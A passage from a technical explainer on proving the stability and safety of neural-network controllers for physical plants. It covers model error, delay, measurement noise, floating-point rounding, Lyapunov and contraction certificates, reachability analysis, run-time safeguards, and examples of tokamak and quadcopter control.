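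The proof for the 177-parameter network covers every starting state in its region, provided the plant matches its model and the controller measures the state exactly. A guarantee with 99% probability leaves up to 1% of the starting states uncovered and does not identify which ones.

That 1% can matter far more if the starting states in real use are distributed differently from those in the tests. Hertneck and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both draw their test starts uniformly from the states where MPC has a plan. Suppose a controller fails from 1% of these states, all in one corner of the region, and the real plant starts in that corner whenever it restarts after a power cut. The controller would then fail after every power cut, even though the test result of 99% is correct.

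Failures also accumulate with repeated use. A controller that fails from 1% of random starts and starts once a day will fail three or four times a year on average. More tests make the estimate of this rate more precise, but lowering the rate requires a better network. Showing that it is zero requires an argument that covers untested states. The exact check provides such an argument, but so far only for small networks and linear plants.

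## What a proof leaves open once the controller is deployed

The proof for Li and You's 177-parameter network assumes an exact plant model, exact measurements, and a computer that evaluates the network without rounding. No real machine meets these conditions. Some of the resulting errors are small and bounded, so a proof can include them as an extra disturbance, but others have no known bound.

### When the plant differs from its model

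In the example plant x′ = 1.2x + u with the command u = −0.7x, the state halves at every step. The loop stays stable if the true growth factor is 1.3, or any other value from 1.2 to just below 1.7, but a proof that uses the exact value 1.2 does not cover those plants. A heavier payload, a worn joint or a gust of wind can change a real plant in this way, so a useful proof has to cover a range of plants.

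Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, compare the real loop with a reference loop, which consists of a linear plant model and a trusted controller. Both loops start from the same state. The path of the reference loop is easy to compute, so a bound on the deviation from it limits where the real plant can go. The Keep-Close method has five steps:

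1. Write the real plant as a linear model plus an unknown term, dx/dt = Ax + Bu + B̃δ. The term δ contains everything that the linear model leaves out.
2. Choose the reference loop, dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bû, where û = π*(x̂) is the trusted controller's command.
3. Subtract one from the other. The deviation ζ = x − x̂ starts at zero and follows dζ/dt = Aζ + B(u − û) + B̃δ.
4. Split the difference between the commands into [π(x̂) − π*(x̂)] + [π(x) − π(x̂)], where π is the network. The first bracket is the command error on the reference path. By the mean value theorem, the second is the network's slope at a point between x̂ and x, multiplied by ζ.
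5. Describe the unknown parts by inequalities, and use a Lyapunov function to bound the deviation.

The inequalities in the last step are integral quadratic constraints. For example, if an unknown term q always lies between 0 and 0.364 times its input p, then q(0.364p − q) is never negative, and neither is its integral over time. The solver needs only this inequality, not a formula for q. Other constraints of the same type describe time delays and unmodelled dynamics.

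The method can produce two bounds on the difference between the real output y and the reference output ŷ:

- ‖y − ŷ‖₂ < γM, which limits the deviation accumulated over the whole run;
- max |y − ŷ| < σM, which limits the deviation at every moment.

‖z‖₂ is the square root of the integral of z² over time, and M measures the size of the reference state and any outside command signal in the same way.

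A case with one state shows how the bounds arise. Let the model be dx/dt = x + u and the trusted command −2x, so that dx̂/dt = −x̂. The real plant's growth rate may be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The network outputs zero at zero, and its slope stays between −2.1 and −1.9. The model error and the command error then each add at most 0.1|x̂| to the deviation's rate of change, while the loop shrinks the deviation at a rate of at least 0.8:

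d|ζ|/dt ≤ −0.8|ζ| + 0.2|x̂|.

This gives γ = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and σ = 0.2/√1.6, or about 0.16. From a start at x = 1, M is 0.71, so the deviation never exceeds 0.11. The true worst-case deviation is 0.08.

### The robot arm and the lander

Zenati and Aouf's first example is a simulated robot arm with one joint and a network with 13 hidden neurons. Gravity acts on the arm in proportion to sin θ, where θ is the joint angle, but the linear model uses θ itself. The unknown term is therefore θ − sin θ, which lies between 0 and 0.364θ when θ is between 0 and 90°, with mirrored limits for negative angles down to −90°. The reported bound is γ = 0.04009.

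Zenati and Aouf use γ to draw a band around the reference angle and show that the simulated arm stays inside it. But γ bounds ‖z‖₂, which accumulates the deviation over time, so it does not guarantee that the arm stays inside the band at every moment. With M = 1, the band would extend 0.04 to each side, yet a deviation of 1 radian that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second has ‖z‖₂ = 0.01 and satisfies the bound. The second bound, σ, would justify such a band, but both examples report only γ.

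The network's printed slopes also conflict with the result. They imply a slope of 11.21 with respect to θ near rest, which gives the linearised arm the equation θ″ + 2θ′ − 1.21θ = 0. This equation is unstable, so no finite γ could hold. The simulated arm tracks its reference well, which suggests that the slopes are misprinted, but readers cannot reproduce the bound from them.

The second example is a simulated Mars lander that uses a guidance method from the Apollo programme. The network has three hidden layers of 40 neurons each. The unknown term is the part of the air drag that the linear model misses, and the drag itself stays below 2% of the engine's maximum thrust. The values of γ are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16 for the three position coordinates and between 0.01 and 0.03 for the velocities.

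In 100 simulated landings, the lander started more than 8 km from the target in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other. It landed within 170 metres of the target in the first direction and 460 metres in the second. Zenati and Aouf also plot a run they label a failed landing, although its path stays inside the computed band. A bound on the deviation is therefore useful only if it is smaller than the error a safe landing can tolerate.

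### Sampling and delay

The Keep-Close analysis can include a delay in the plant, though neither example contains one. It assumes that the controller acts continuously, and Zenati and Aouf acknowledge that it does not cover sampling, the rounding of signals or the time a digital controller takes to compute a command. The analysis also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

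These effects can destabilise a loop that is stable in theory. With dx/dt = x + u and u = −2x, the state decays steadily to zero. If the computer updates the command only every h units of time and holds it in between, each update multiplies the state by 2 − eʰ, so the loop is stable only if h is below ln 3, or about 1.1. If the computer updates continuously but each command arrives τ units of time late, the loop is stable only if τ is below π/(3√3), or about 0.6.

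The actual limit on delay can be much tighter. The deeper quadcopter networks that Izzo and colleagues tested tolerated only 0.02 to 0.09 seconds. A discrete-time proof accounts for sampling, but it must still include any delay between the measurement and the command.

### Errors in the measured state

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* assumes that the controller measures the state instantly and exactly. In practice, the network receives x + n, where x is the true state and n is the measurement error. If the size of n never exceeds η and the network's slope never exceeds L, the error changes the command by at most Lη. We can treat this change as additional command error in the proof.

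With a measurement error n of size at most η, the loop in the example plant becomes x′ = 0.5x − 0.7n, so the state settles within 1.4η of the goal. A steep network is much more sensitive to measurement error. With the Lipschitz constant of 208 that Alsmeier and colleagues reached for their pendulum network, an error of 0.001 could change the command by up to about 0.2.

A bound η may be available for a simple position sensor, but it is much harder to find when another neural network estimates the state from camera images or LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. CPS-VO (2023), a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems, describes a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that aims to provide such bounds in two ways.

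One way to keep the error bounded on untested inputs is to use monotone networks, whose output never falls when an input rises. The outputs at two tested inputs then enclose the outputs at every input between them, so a finite number of tests can support a bound on untested inputs. However, monotone networks are harder to train. The other way is to add a supervisor that overrides the network's estimate when necessary to keep the error within its bound. The project plans to develop one for finding a vehicle's position by matching sets of LiDAR points. The project description includes aims but no results.

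### Starts and conditions outside the tests

A probabilistic guarantee from uniformly drawn test starts can still be useful when real starts are distributed differently, provided that no state is more than a known factor k times as likely in use as in the tests. The probability of failure is then at most k times as large. Suppose real starts are spread evenly over only 5% of the tested region, so that k = 20. The 500,000 successful runs in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* bounded the failure probability at 0.0023%, and this bound rises to 0.046%. The paper's formal test of the command error left up to 9.5% of starts outside its guarantee. Multiplying that by 20 gives more than 100%, so the formal test provides no useful bound for these starts.

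No value of k works for a start outside the tested region. The same is true if the plant changes, even if the starts don't, because the tests were run on a different plant. One remedy is to draw the plant's uncertain properties, such as its mass or friction, at random along with each start. The result then covers the combined distribution of starts and properties, but it applies to real plants only if they vary as they did in the tests.

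### Computer arithmetic

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format has no room for the last digit of 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting before adding gives 1. The output of a network therefore depends on the order of its additions, which can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

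Most verification tools analyse the network as if it used exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built image classifiers whose behaviour changes with the numerical precision or the order of addition. The same network could classify 98% of test images correctly in one computing environment and 0.1% in another. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed the bad behaviour in two of the four kinds of network. The set-ups included versions of β-CROWN, which belongs to a family of tools that researchers also use to verify controllers.

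These networks were designed to mislead the tools, so they don't show how often ordinary networks fail. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined both ordinary networks and networks with weights altered to amplify rounding. A classifier is robust at an input if no change below a given size alters the label it assigns. For ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates of robustness only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared for changes between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. For the altered networks, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for ordinary test images were false at the usual sizes of change.

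Murray calculates how far rounding can move the network's output and adds this amount to the margin that the certificate requires. The calculation has to cover all inputs near the tested one and rule out numbers too large for the format. It takes milliseconds per image. For computers that always perform the operations in the same order, Szász and colleagues suggest instead that the verifier follow exactly that order, precision and rounding rule.

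A third option is to verify the program code itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight general software-checking tools on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. One of the test functions, x/(1 + |x|), always rises with x in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and a slightly smaller value at x = 15.000003.

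All this work concerns classifiers or isolated code, but rounding affects a controller in a similar way, by adding a small error to the command. Its importance depends on the other errors. Suppose that in the example plant the command error is at most 0.05, the measurement error at most 0.01, the rounding error at most 0.000001, and the growth factor between 1.15 and 1.25. Then

|x′| ≤ 0.55|x| + 0.05 + 0.007 + 0.000001,

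and the state settles within 0.127 of the goal. Rounding makes practically no difference here. Without a calculated bound, though, nobody can rule out that a particular network amplifies it.

### Verifying a Lyapunov function directly

Every proof based on command error needs a reference controller and a network that stays close to it. A direct search for a Lyapunov function needs neither, because it only checks whether the function decreases when the network controls the plant. The function can be a second neural network trained alongside the controller.

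Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, do this for plants with disturbances. They study

dx/dt = f(x, u) + Gd,

where the disturbance d may change with time and state but never exceeds a known limit ε(x). The matrix G determines which parts of the state it can affect. For a controller π, the function V changes at a rate of at most

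H(x) = ∇V·f(x, π(x)) + ‖Gᵀ∇V‖ε(x).

If H is sufficiently negative everywhere outside a small ball around the goal, the state ends up in a small region around the goal and stays there. For example, let dx/dt = −x + d, with |d| ≤ ε(x) = 0.1 + 0.2|x|, and let V = x². Then H = −1.6x² + 0.2|x|, which is negative whenever |x| exceeds 0.125. The limit on d can include model error, so the approach also works with an inexact plant model if that limit is known.

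Training starts from the linear-quadratic regulator and its Lyapunov function. The loss penalises sampled states where the learned Lyapunov function V is not positive or does not decrease fast enough. It also penalises low values of V on the boundary of the allowed region, because the proof covers a set {V ≤ c} that must fit inside that boundary. Checking samples does not prove that the conditions hold between them, so a separate program checks the trained networks.

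This program uses branch and bound. It divides the region into boxes and computes an upper bound on H in each, splitting any box whose bound is not negative and repeating the test on the smaller boxes. Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes needed. Suppose a simple bound is off by the width of the box, while a more refined one is off by the width squared. For an accuracy of 0.01, the simple bound needs boxes of width 0.01 and the refined one needs boxes of width 0.1. With six state variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, that is a trillion boxes for the simple bound and a million for the refined one.

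Wei and colleagues get such refined limits by using networks with a fixed maximum slope, whose second and third derivatives they can also bound. This restriction barely limits the choice of V, because a Lyapunov function remains valid when multiplied by a positive number. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a quadrotor moving in a plane and a robot arm.

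Such a check is hardest at the goal, where both V and its rate of decrease approach zero and any numerical tolerance is too large. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that some earlier verified functions fail to certify convergence near the goal for this reason, and offers a method that covers every state in the verified region. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding a small ball around the goal, so they prove that the state stays near the goal but not that it gets there.

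*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a network whose structure guarantees that V is positive, so only the remaining conditions need checking. It checks them using mixed-integer programs with quadratic terms, then extends the certified region without retraining. The method works in discrete time, and extending it to plants with more state variables remains future work. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025) covers continuous-time systems. Its first stage produces an almost working controller and Lyapunov function, and its second refines them. For the final proof, it adapts the verifier α,β-CROWN, which previously could not handle the derivatives in dV/dt.

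### A proof for ten state variables

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies a controller for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. Training the controller and its certificate took less than ten minutes, excluding compilation time. For comparison, Fabiani and Goulart's exact check of command error took up to 35 minutes for linear plants with at most eight state variables.

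Their proof shows contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. They measure the distance between trajectories with a second network, so that the distance can depend on the state. If a planned flight path x_p(t) with commands u_p(t) obeys the plant's equations, the controller

u = π(x) − π(x_p) + u_p

makes the quadrotor converge to it under an additional condition on the distance measure. On the planned path itself, the first two terms cancel and the quadrotor receives the planned command.

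Contraction over a whole region can be proved by computing an interval for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix and showing that every matrix within these intervals satisfies the contraction condition. Checking every combination of endpoints would require checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, which is more than 10³⁰. A known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel, but the number still doubles with each additional state variable.

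The certificate applies only while the trajectories stay inside the region, and the definition does not require the region to be invariant. For example, the system dx/dt = 2 − x satisfies the contraction condition on the interval from −1 to 1, but all its trajectories converge to x = 2, so every trajectory that starts in the interval leaves it. Proving that the quadrotor stays inside its region requires a separate argument.

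### Computing the reachable states

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once. It starts with a box that contains all possible initial states, computes a box that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats. If no box touches a forbidden state, the controller is safe for that many steps. If a later box also fits inside the first, the argument repeats from there, and the controller is safe forever.

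But the boxes can grow much faster than the true sets. In the example plant, suppose x lies between −1 and 1. Then 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and the command −0.7x lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Adding these intervals gives −1.9 to 1.9, although the true next state is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The computed interval is too wide because the addition treats the two terms as independent, even though both contain the same x.

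Harapanahalli and colleagues call this the dependency problem and use linear bounds to reduce it. For example, if the network's command always lies within 0.05 of −0.7x, the next state lies within 0.05 of 0.5x, and so between −0.55 and 0.55. The way a formula is written also affects the bounds. In one of their examples, two algebraically equal formulas gave the intervals −5.75 to 1.5 and −5 to 0. Contraction requires a value of at most zero, so only the second interval proves it.

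### Safeguards that act at run time

A safeguard checks each command before it reaches the plant, so the network itself doesn't need a proof. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* mentions two types from earlier work. One replaces an unsafe command with one from a backup controller, and the other, called projection, moves the command to a nearby safe value. Both can increase computation or make the control worse.

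Suppose the example plant follows x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with limits |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1 and a disturbance |w| ≤ 0.05. The next state is safe for every disturbance if 1.2x + u lies between −0.95 and 0.95. At x = 0.9, the command u must therefore be at most −0.13. If the network outputs 0.2, projection changes it to −0.13, and the next state is 0.95 plus the disturbance. A backup controller with u = −0.7x would instead apply −0.63 and bring the state to 0.45 plus the disturbance.

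The safeguard depends on its own plant model. If the true growth factor is 1.3, the projected command of −0.13 takes the state from 0.9 to 1.04, beyond the limit even without a disturbance. Allowing for factors up to 1.3 lowers the largest safe command to −0.22. Measurement error requires a similar reduction. The safeguard therefore needs bounds on the model error, the disturbance and the measurement error, as a stability proof does.

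The safeguard also needs a set of states from which a safe command always exists. With growth factors up to 1.3, the plant needs a command of −0.35 or less at x = 1. An actuator limited to 0.3 could not provide that command, so the safeguard would have to act earlier and keep the state in a smaller set. Computing such a set becomes difficult with many state variables.

A controller can keep the state within the limits and still never reach the goal. If the network always outputs zero and there is no disturbance, the state grows from any positive start until projection stops it at 0.95, and it stays there. A backup controller avoids this if it keeps control until the state is close to the goal. If control returns to the network after one step, the state grows again and the two controllers alternate indefinitely.

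### Neural controllers on real machines

Some neural controllers have worked on real machines without a stability proof. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported in Nature that a network had controlled the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They trained the network in a simulator while varying uncertain properties of the plasma. On the machine, it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times per second. A conventional controller ran the start of each experiment, and the network took over at a fixed time.

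In 2023, researchers at Delft University of Technology and the European Space Agency flew a small quadcopter using a network that had learned from optimal trajectories and commanded the rotor speeds without a conventional controller in between. The flights revealed turning forces that the model had left out. The researchers retrained the network on trajectories that included such forces, estimated the forces on board during flight and gave the network those estimates as extra inputs. This corrected for a model error they had found by testing, but it does not bound errors that did not appear in those flights.
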